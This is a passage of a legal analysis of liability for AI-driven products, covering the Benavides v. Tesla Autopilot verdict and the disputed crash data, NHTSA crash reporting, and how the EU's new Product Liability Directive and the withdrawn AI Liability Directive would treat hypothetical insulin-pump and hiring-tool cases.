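After a serious crash, a Tesla packs its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and uploads it to the company. Engineers can use the file to make a video of what the car detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some logs, but said it had never received the snapshot.

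The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs had enlisted a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who took Autopilot computers apart as a hobby. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but he objected strongly because the unit might update itself and overwrite the data. In October, he opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents and within minutes found the data, marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

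Tesla says it searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the journey, found neither, and mistakenly concluded that the car had never sent the file. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but told the jury that it would never have hidden the data, which showed that McGee had time to react.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up, alleging that somebody had tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers, that Tesla had talked a police investigator out of asking for it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Some of the evidence is awkward for Tesla. A Tesla technician who had examined the car's computers for the police swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a member of the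 Autopilot team that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy.

The plaintiffs asked Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Either order would have relieved them of having to prove the defect. She refused both in the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), issued that April. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but the evidence did not persuade her that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She also found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered, because they now had the data and three months to prepare for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

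Under the second finding, the plaintiffs weakened their case for a sanction by recovering the data, but they would probably have done no better if they had failed. Had the police scrapped the computers, the plaintiffs would have had no snapshot and no confirmation that Tesla had ever received one, so they could hardly have proved that Tesla was hiding it.

An adverse inference would have faced the same difficulty, because Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent. The rule also applies only if the lost records can't be restored or replaced. In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019), passengers asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to allow or require the jury to infer that overwritten camera footage was unfavourable to the cruise line. The judge described the question as how much the missing videos were worth. People who were there can at least describe what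 a security camera would have filmed, but no witness on Card Sound Road could have described what Autopilot's software had recognised, so a lost snapshot would be much harder to replace with other evidence.

In a different case, a Florida state judge was more severe with Tesla. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the company produced 123,000 pages of testing documents and other material in July 2025, after court orders dating from 2023. In October the judge found that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for those orders and imposed sanctions under a rule that lets courts treat disputed facts as established. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes this finding to Bloom.

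### How the jury divided the blame

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The victim in *Benavides* was a third party, a first for such a case according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, so jurors could blame the driver heavily and still compensate the people he had hit.

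The plaintiffs won by producing evidence, and the court never formally shifted a burden to Tesla. Florida does not apply the *Barker* rule, Bloom had refused to treat the defect as proved, and the jury could not presume a defect from Tesla's failure to disclose evidence, as a European court sometimes can under the new Product Liability Directive. The snapshot was an important part of the plaintiffs' evidence. The jury watched a video in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through where the couple were standing.

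Both sides told the jury the video supported them, and it did not settle causation. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, which is very little time for a man reaching for his phone to hear an alarm, look up and brake. Automatic braking could have slowed the car considerably. The plaintiffs said further data, also recovered late, showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have allowed nearly four seconds. But McGee accepted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet.

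Even with the data, the parties described the warnings differently. Bloom's order mentions a visual alert to McGee 66 seconds before the crash that cruise control would not brake, and another when Autopilot shut itself off. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counted four visual warnings and an audible one in the last 75 seconds.

The missing data may also have mattered in another way. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. But Tesla says in the same motion that she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt", meaning that the company had hidden the snapshot because it knew Autopilot was to blame. An adverse inference fills a gap in the evidence, but the jurors had already seen the snapshot. The lawyers were asking them to infer what Tesla itself believed about Autopilot.

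Nobody knows how much weight the jurors gave to this. Cummings told a reporter she thought they had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up, but she was a witness, not a juror. If she is right, the jury punished Tesla for something the judge had not found proved. Tesla's best answer to the accusation is that a company has no reason to hide helpful evidence, but this is less convincing if nobody at Tesla had looked at the snapshot, because the company could not have known whether it was helpful.

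### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

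In July several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to reject what it sees as a new duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, cut punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under that cap, Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

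Most of this is about money, but one objection in Tesla's post-trial motion matters for other disputes over AI. The company argued that the jury should not have heard about its handling of the data, because what a carmaker does after a crash has no bearing on whether the car was defective. The argument is sound as far as the design is concerned. But if the appeals court agrees, a company that negligently fails to find its records will risk little more than paying the other side's costs, and will have less reason to search hard. Claimants who recover the data themselves could still show it to the jury, but could not explain why they had to recover it.

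### Thirty seconds before a crash

The plaintiffs did not obtain a full record of what Autopilot had done until more than five years after the crash. A federal rule now requires manufacturers to report a much simpler fact within days, namely that a driver-assistance system like Autopilot was in use around the time of certain crashes. The rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, the system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

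The Key Largo crash predates the order, but it shows why the 30-second window is useful. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, so Tesla could have truthfully said that the system was off at the moment of collision. Under the 30-second test, the system counts as on, and nobody has to work out which functions the accelerator had suspended or what McGee expected the car to do.

A report is not an admission of fault. The window can include crashes that the software had nothing to do with. For example, a driver might switch the system off, overtake a lorry by hand and hit a tree 25 seconds later. The window can also miss crashes that the software did influence. Someone who has grown used to Autopilot may stop watching the road even when it is switched off, and a resulting crash would not count. In the terms of the housing case, the order establishes that the software was used,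 but not that it influenced the crash or malfunctioned.

Bloom's treatment of other Autopilot crashes shows that a court needs to know more than whether Autopilot was active. In the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, she told the plaintiffs to provide eight kinds of information about each crash they wanted to mention at trial, including whether Autopilot was active, the type of collision, the alleged defect and any differences from the Autopilot in McGee's car. She eventually admitted crashes described in an NHTSA report, but only as evidence that Tesla had known about them, and told the jury not to infer that a defect had caused any of them.

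The reports are also a poor basis for comparing manufacturers. A company whose cars upload data automatically, like Tesla, learns about many crashes that a rival would hear of only if a customer complained, so better records can make a company look more dangerous. The figures also omit the miles driven with each system on, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. The manufacturer usually determines from its own data whether the system was engaged, and Tesla's failure to find the snapshot, even if innocent, is a reason for NHTSA to check some of those answers.

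The reports are more useful for helping investigators decide which crashes to examine. If twenty of them describe cars running through T-junctions at night, NHTSA can demand the full data for those crashes without first proving that anything was wrong with the software. A similar rule for the housing agency might require it to report every refusal in which an official had opened a risk score within the previous day. The applicant would then know that the agency had used the software on her file, and an inspector could choose refusals to examine. She would still have to prove that the score had changed the official's mind.

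## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

In the Florida case, Tesla avoided a serious penalty for failing to find its crash data because the judge was not persuaded that anybody had deliberately hidden it. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, the court presumes that the product was defective, whether or not the failure was deliberate. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it.

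Like the 1985 law, the directive imposes strict liability. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that tested its product conscientiously may therefore still have to pay. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person starts with the burden of persuasion on all three points, but a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both in five situations.

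### Software, updates and advice

The 1985 law left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new definition includes software. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, this covers AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's system. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

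Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A company that designs a system to keep learning also remains liable if the system learns to do something harmful.

The directive does not treat information as a product, however. *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) collects expert opinions for a hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament. In one, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner concludes that the directive does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even if somebody follows it and falls ill. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about a newspaper's health tip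 under the old law. Wagner thinks the exclusion is right because product liability is poorly suited to weighing free expression against other rights.

With AI, defective products may be hard to distinguish from bad advice. A machine that injects the wrong dose of a drug is clearly defective. If an app displays the same wrong dose for the patient to inject, the error could be either a software defect or bad advice.

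### Which products, and in which countries

The directive covers products that a business first supplies in the EU after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old law, although a software update that substantially changes a product can make it count as new. The directive's original text said "after 9 December" and kept the old law for products supplied before that date, so neither law covered a product first supplied on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

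National governments have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany followed in October, when its parliament passed the necessary act, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

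The delay matters to injured people because they generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that informative rulings will take time even in countries that have adopted the directive, because someone must first buy a new product and be injured by it.

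### An insulin pump and a disputed override

Suppose a retired teacher in Leipzig with diabetes buys a new insulin pump in 2027. AI software in the pump reads a glucose sensor and calculates each dose, but the user can override it by typing in a different dose. One night the pump delivers nine units instead of his usual one, and he collapses and breaks his hip. The maker says he overrode the AI, but he says he was asleep. The pump's screen shows the size of the dose but not whether the software or the user set it, and the full log is on the maker's server.

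Nobody disputes that the teacher was using an AI system, but the maker disputes its influence, because the AI's calculation made no difference if the teacher typed in the nine himself. The teacher also has to prove that the system malfunctioned, which in product liability law means that it was defective.

An override would not necessarily defeat his claim. A court must consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they are not concentrating, and a warning in the manual does not make an unsafe design safe. A pump that accepts nine times the usual dose in the middle of the night without requiring confirmation may be defective even if he did type the number. The court could then reduce or refuse his compensation because he was partly at fault. If a visiting nurse had typed the number, the court could not reduce his compensation on that ground, because a third party's mistake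 does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Under this rule, Tesla could not have limited its share of the compensation to 33% by blaming the driver.

### Getting the maker's files

Under Article 9, the teacher has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. His hospital records, the sensor readings on his phone and the dose on the pump's screen should be enough. The court must then order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. He could probably get the log for that night, test results for the pump's software and reports of similar incidents, but not the design files for every pump the company sells.

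The maker can also ask for evidence, such as the data on the claimant's phone. If the maker's own files contain trade secrets, the court can limit who reads them or attends the hearing. The court can also order the maker to present complicated evidence in an easily understood form, which, according to the recitals, may mean compiling a new document.

This should help with the problem that Cen and colleagues found in American lawsuits, where claimants needed evidence to get evidence. How much it helps depends on how national courts interpret "plausible". According to Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), the German government's notes on its bill treat a claim as plausible if it would succeed assuming the alleged facts were true. That is a low bar, but a stricter court might want an expert report on the pump before ordering disclosure of the log, even though the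 expert would need the log to write it.

The teacher gets these rights only after he has sued, so he has to risk the cost of a lawsuit before he knows what the log contains. The directive also gives him no right to evidence from anyone except the defendant. If a separate company runs the server for the glucose sensor, he has to rely on national law to get its records.

### Five routes to a presumption

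Article 10 contains the five presumptions:

| Route | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure, 10(2)(a) | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| Breach of a safety rule, 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
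| Obvious malfunction, 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
| Typical damage, 10(3) | The product was defective, and defects of this kind typically cause such damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Excessive difficulty, 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

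The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive does not specify how convincing the rebuttal has to be, and national law sets the general standard of proof. German courts normally require proof that the presumed fact is untrue, as North Dakota's do. In a country where contrary evidence is enough, a sworn statement from one of the pump's engineers might defeat the presumption.

If the court orders the maker to hand over the log and the maker sends only a user manual, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The maker could rebut this presumption with tests showing that the pump was safe, though a judge may ask why it produced the tests but not the log.

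The teacher has not won yet, because the presumption covers only the defect. Kulaga told the Bundestag that a company that doesn't disclose its evidence loses the case, but the teacher still has to prove that the AI set the dose, which the maker denies. He could try either of the two routes to causation, but neither fits well. The typical-damage route requires an "established" defect, and it is unclear whether a presumed one is enough. The excessive-difficulty route applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", and the maker has disclosed almost none. A sensible court would probably not let a company benefit from withholding evidence, and national law may allow the judge to draw an adverse inference about the override. But the directive's wording gives the teacher the least help in proving that the AI set the dose, even though the maker is withholding the log that would show whether it did.

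**Breach of a safety rule.** If the law requires such pumps to keep a log and this one can't, the court must presume a defect. The maker could answer that its pump did comply, that the rule has nothing to do with overdoses, or that the pump was safe anyway. The last answer may not be available. Wagner points out that under Article 7 a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, while under Article 10 the court only presumes that it is. The two provisions conflict, and he expects the Court of Justice will have to decide between them.

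This route is useful when the log is missing. Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker has, so a company that never recorded the dose may have nothing to disclose and face no penalty for non-disclosure. But if the company had a legal duty to keep logs, breaching that duty can trigger the presumption. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. As originally adopted, it applied this duty to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it further. A pump sold before the duty applies does not breach it, so any delay increases the number of products that can lack logs without triggering the presumption.

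The postponement has a limited effect on the teacher because medical devices must also meet older safety rules. He could also argue that people are entitled to expect a machine that injects insulin while they sleep to keep a log, but he would then have to prove the defect without a presumption. The postponement does more harm to people injured by products that only the AI Act requires to keep a log.

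**Obvious malfunction.** The European Union gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which is very close to what happened to Gladys Escola. If the pump had emptied its whole reservoir in a minute, the teacher could use this route, and the maker would have to show that something other than a defect caused the failure, such as damage to the pump after he bought it. But some people with diabetes do take nine units, so that dose isn't obviously wrong unless he can first rule out the override. AI systems often fail by producing a plausible but incorrect answer, and this route will rarely help in such cases.

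Suppose tests show that version 4.2 of the pump's software misreads the sensor when the user lies on it, and then gives too much insulin. If the teacher proves that he had this version, he can probably establish the defect, because a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Copies of a program also vary less than physical products such as bottles. Collapse is a typical effect of too much insulin, so the court presumes that the defect caused his fall. The maker can rebut this presumption by producing a log entry for the override.

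The directive works best here. The maker now needs the log to win, and the log is the best evidence of whether the AI or the teacher chose the dose. But the teacher had to prove the defect first, which may require an expensive expert, a recall or an earlier victim's lawsuit. A recall is evidence of a defect but does not by itself create a presumption of one.

**Excessive difficulty.** Suppose the maker discloses everything, but no expert can work out from the AI model's millions of parameters why it might have chosen nine units. The teacher must give reasons why proof is excessively difficult, but he doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI works. He must also show that a defect is likely. He might point to similar incidents and to never having overridden the pump before. The maker can dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove that the model worked properly.

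How much this route helps claimants depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely makes a claim meaningfully easier to prove. Irish civil courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so the "likely" standard may add little there. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a looser version of "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the rule that member states cannot be more or less generous than the directive.

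A judge might also decide that the override is not difficult to prove, because whether a man pressed some buttons at three in the morning is a simple fact, even if the AI is complicated. The teacher could reply that the directive mentions technical complexity only as a leading example, and that even a simple fact can be excessively difficult to prove without a reliable log.

### Evidence or settlements

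If the log clearly shows the override, the maker will produce it. If it shows that the AI chose the nine units, the maker can disclose it and lose, withhold it and risk losing anyway, or pay the teacher before the court orders anything. Suppose his claim is worth €90,000 and the same software has injured 400 other people. If they all found out and had similar claims, disclosure could cost the company about €36 million, much more than paying the teacher alone.

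Under the directive, the company can still settle and require confidentiality. The directive requires states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will collect these in a public database. The database will not include settlements or unappealed rulings from lower courts. The published cases will probably overrepresent those that manufacturers thought they could win, so a researcher who relied on them would underestimate how often medical AI fails.

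Settlements compensate people, which is the directive's main purpose, and a company that keeps paying has a reason to repair its software. The teacher may well prefer €90,000 this year to a judgment in four years. But the presumption is less likely to get a company to disclose evidence when many other people would benefit from that evidence.

### What a judge can do with the log

A judge may not need much technical knowledge to rule on the override. The court could order the maker to turn 60,000 lines of log into a one-page timeline showing each sensor reading, the dose the AI proposed, any number the user typed and the dose the pump delivered. The teacher's expert could check the timeline against the original log.

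But the maker's software also produces the log, so the log may be wrong, as Horizon's records were. A pump with a faulty touchscreen could record an override that nobody intended. The teacher should ask for a list of known faults in the pump's controls as well as the log for that night.

Judges have a harder time deciding whether an AI model is defective, and secrecy can add to the difficulty. Kulaga wants Germany to copy an Austrian rule that lets a company show its secrets only to a court-appointed expert, who then gives the court a summary without the confidential parts. Wagner also calls for a procedure that keeps secrets from the other side.

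This would be better than no disclosure, and a neutral expert may be more reliable than one hired by either side. But the teacher could not tell whether the expert had examined the right things. In the American DNA cases, the published description of FST's method omitted the step that overstated guilt, and reviewers found it only by reading the code. A reasonable compromise would be to show the material to the teacher's own expert, under a duty of secrecy, but not to the teacher.

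### Industry and consumer groups

German industry mainly objects that the disclosure rules resemble American discovery. Kulaga argues that they conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure and that a competitor could secretly use a claimant to obtain trade secrets. Under the draft he was commenting on, a court could fine somebody up to €100,000 or detain them for up to six months for misusing such secrets, but he thinks many secrets are worth more than the maximum fine. He also fears that the end of the €500 threshold for property damage, together with outside funding for lawsuits, will encourage collective claims. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK also expects people to become more willing to sue.

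His objection about record-keeping is more interesting. He says companies will have to document development and testing without gaps, because a court may hold a failed test against a company that can't show what it changed afterwards. That is a real burden for a firm with ten employees, but it seems reasonable to require a record of failed tests and repairs from a company whose software injects insulin. The greater danger is that a company stops writing down its failures, since it can't disclose a record it never made. Safety rules that require test records would address this better than the presumption about non-disclosure.

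Consumer groups think the new rules do not go far enough. In his opinion for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), Felix Methmann asks for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit starts and for access to the files of product safety authorities, which might already hold twenty reports about the teacher's pump. The federation also wants consumers to be free to tell consumer organisations about wrongdoing they discover in confidential material. That freedom would help the other 400 users, but it would not apply if the maker settled before disclosing anything.

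Methmann also describes people who were severely burned by heated insoles bought through Amazon and Shein. Their lawyers could neither reach the sellers in China nor identify the manufacturer. The directive lets injured people instead sue importers, manufacturers' representatives in the EU and, in some cases, warehouses and online platforms. But he says the named representative often does not exist, and a presumption doesn't help someone who can't find a defendant. The federation wants certified representatives and, if enough such cases emerge, a compensation fund that the state does not pay for.

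The two sides also disagree about a defence that is particularly relevant to AI. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The federation expects AI companies to use this defence more often and wants a fund for people who lose because of it. Wagner replies that no manufacturer is known to have used it successfully in Germany in 40 years. That record is weaker evidence for learning systems than for products such as bottles and brakes, because the makers of learning systems may be unable to predict every failure. However, a court could answer that they knew the system might behave unexpectedly and sold it anyway.

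Wagner considers most of industry's complaints too late in any case. Companies should have raised them while the EU was negotiating the directive, because the German parliament must adopt it and cannot correct it.

### Refused benefits, credit and visas

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough to bring a claim.

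None of these presumptions therefore helps the woman who was refused a housing allowance, a borrower with a wrong credit score, or a student whose visa an officer refused with the help of software. Each of them may have lost more than the man with the broken hip, and may know even less about the system. The same limit applies when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or pays the wrong person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not for the money the agent loses.

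The housing applicant might try to get around the exclusion if the refusal caused a diagnosed depression, because that counts as an injury. She would have to persuade a court that a scoring tool is unsafe when it misreads payslips, and that this defect caused her illness. She would also have to sue the tool's developer rather than the agency, which only deployed it. The directive makes a deployer liable as a manufacturer only in some cases, such as when it built the tool for its own use.

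These people may still have claims under other laws, including data protection and discrimination law, but the directive's rules on evidence do not apply to those claims. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap for fault-based claims. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

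## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the Product Liability Directive and a second law that could have helped people the first leaves out, such as the housing applicant. The Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) covered every kind of damage for which national law allows compensation, including discrimination. The defendant could be a company that merely used an AI system or, in some cases, a public authority. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, before the European Parliament or the member states had settled their positions.

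Unlike the product rules, the proposal applied only to claims based on fault. The claimant had to show that somebody had broken a duty, for example by using a tool against its instructions, and that this had caused her loss. The Commission thought causation would be especially hard to prove with AI, because a system that outsiders can't easily understand stands between the breach and the loss. It therefore proposed to presume part of the causal chain. The presumption did not cover whether an AI system had influenced a human decision, the point that Canada's immigration department and UnitedHealth disputed.

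### Getting the employer's records

Suppose an accountant in Ghent applies for a job at a logistics company, along with 800 other people. The company uses an AI tool that scores each applicant out of 100 and deducts points for gaps in employment. Under the tool's instructions, employers should enter maternity leave as time in work, so that mothers do not lose points for it. The company's staff skip this step. The tool treats the accountant's year of maternity leave as unemployment and scores her at 38, and she receives a rejection the next morning.

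She knows only that she was qualified and that the company advertises its "AI-assisted recruitment". Under Article 3 of the proposal, she could have asked the company for its records and, if it refused, asked a court to order their disclosure before deciding whether to sue. She would have had to make her claim plausible, as claimants under the Product Liability Directive must, but they have to sue before they can get records. If she had sued the company, she could also have obtained records from the tool's developer, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get them from the company.

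Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems, which under the AI Act include tools that filter or evaluate job applicants. Its limits on disclosure were much the same as those in the product rules. The court could also order the company to preserve evidence, which might have prevented a log from being deleted overnight.

If the employer had disobeyed a disclosure order in her lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The employer could then have tried to rebut the presumption. Refusing the request in her first letter would not have triggered it.

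The evidence also had to be about the AI system. The log of scores would clearly have qualified. But a record of how long a recruiter had her CV open might be in a separate personnel program, and the employer could have argued that Article 3 did not cover it.

### From fault to output to damage

Article 4 divided the claim into steps:

| Step | Who had to prove it | What it means for the accountant |
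|---|---|---|
| Fault | The claimant, unless the court presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order | The company ignored the instructions about maternity leave |
| Fault to output | Presumed if "reasonably likely"; the defendant could rebut it | The wrong entry lowered her score |
| Output to damage | The claimant | The low score led to her rejection |
| Damage | The claimant, under national law | She lost the job, or a real chance of it |

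Only a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred" counted as fault. The instruction about maternity leave qualifies because it is meant to stop the tool from penalising mothers. If the company had only failed to file paperwork about the tool, she could not have used the presumption.

The rules for developers of high-risk systems were narrower, requiring the claimant to prove one of five kinds of breach of the AI Act: poor training data, too little transparency, a design that people could not properly oversee, inadequate accuracy or security, or failure to correct or withdraw a faulty system. Most of these would be very hard to prove without the developer's files.

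The proposal's main benefit for claimants was the presumption that the fault had affected the output. The accountant would not have needed an expert to trace the missing entry through the model and show that it had lowered her score by, say, 30 points. It would have been enough that such a mistake was likely to lower a score. The Commission gave the example of a company that operates an AI system outside its permitted area and causes damage there.

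A company using a high-risk system could have avoided this presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. The incentive is sensible, because a company with a clear log would have been better off than one without. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link.

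The accountant would still have had to prove that the score led to the rejection. The proposal would have helped her explain why the score was wrong, but only after she had proved that link. If the employer had disobeyed a disclosure order, the court could have presumed the breach and then perhaps its effect on the score, but it could not have used either presumption to find that anybody had acted on the score.

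### When the employer says that a recruiter decided

The proposal's fifteenth recital left some disputes about an AI's influence out of the scheme. It stated that there was "no need to cover" damage caused by a human assessment followed by a human act, if the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than it would be without AI.

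This works reasonably well when the person who acted on the AI's output was careless. If a surgeon follows an AI recommendation that any competent colleague would have rejected, the patient can sue the surgeon for negligence. But the surgeon may have had good reason to rely on the recommendation, even though the developer had trained the system badly. The patient can then still identify a human act, but not a negligent one. To hold the developer liable, she has to show that bad training led to a bad recommendation and that the recommendation led to the surgeon's decision, which is surely harder to prove than an ordinary medical mistake.

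The accountant has the same problem. A recruiter who prefers another candidate has usually done nothing unlawful, so tracing the rejection to the recruiter doesn't help the accountant unless she can also show that the score affected the choice.

Her claim's prospects would have depended on what the recruiter did. If the tool automatically rejected everyone below 50, no human assessed her, and she could probably have used the log to prove that the score caused her rejection. She would still have had to prove her loss. Compensation for a lost chance of employment depends on national law, and with 800 other applicants her chance of getting the job may have been small.

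Suppose instead that the recruiter opened only the 60 highest-scoring applications. The company could truthfully say that a person chose whom to interview. But that person never assessed the accountant, so a court should probably have rejected the argument that the tool merely gave advice.

The accountant's claim would most likely have failed if the recruiter had opened her CV, seen the score of 38 beside it and rejected her 40 seconds later. The employer would have argued that the recruiter had read the CV and made up their own mind. If the court had accepted this, the claim would have fallen outside the proposal, and she would have lost the presumption about the effect of the wrong entry. If the court had been unsure, she would still have lost, because she had to prove that the score led to the rejection.

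The employer could have raised the same argument earlier, to resist disclosure. A careful judge might have ordered disclosure of the log to find out whether the tool had only advised the recruiter, since the accountant needed only a plausible claim. A stricter judge might first have required some sign that the tool had done more than advise, and she would again have needed evidence to obtain evidence. The exclusion also gave companies a reason to have somebody approve the tool's rejections with little review. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a year later, set a more realistic test based on how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score.

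### Too weak for some and unnecessary for others

The presumptions were a compromise. In the 233 responses to the Commission's public consultation, consumer organisations, academic institutions and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the whole burden of proof to them. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and promised to reconsider strict liability five years after the rules took effect.

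CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls the proposed directive overly cautious and says existing liability rules can't resolve cases such as a discriminatory hiring tool. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee, by contrast, considered new rules premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history. The committee asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge, to propose rejecting them.

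Another objection was that the new Product Liability Directive already covered software. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in Parliament, was worried about the overlap in 2024 but saw enough loopholes in the product rules to continue. The two directives overlapped for physical injuries such as the retired teacher's broken hip, but hardly at all for the accountant, whose loss is financial and who is complaining about how her employer used the tool.

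### A study that preferred strict liability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) found the proposal both complicated and weak. Bertolini objects that the Commission split causation artificially, on the simplistic assumption that people can easily see what a system did and struggle only to explain why.

Suppose a car whose driver can hand control to software leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. Under the proposal, the owner of the parked vehicle had to prove that the AI system caused the damage before the court could presume anything. This was easy if the whole car counted as the AI system. If the court had to separate the software's part from the driver's, the owner first had to work out most of how the accident happened. Bertolini calls this circular, because the claimant had to prove causation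 to qualify for help proving it. The jury in the Tesla case faced a similar problem.

Bertolini also expected the rules to fit badly with national law. Courts in some countries judge a doctor's conduct in light of all the circumstances, while the proposal defined fault as the breach of a specific duty. A doctor using diagnostic software might have been judged mainly on whether they followed its instructions, while a colleague without the software was judged on the treatment as a whole. The conditions for applying the rules were also vague. One judge might have thought it "reasonably likely" that a missing entry lowered a score, while another might have wanted an expert report first. Claimants would have faced definite legal costs for uncertain benefits, so Bertolini predicted that lawyers would look for more favourable national rules.

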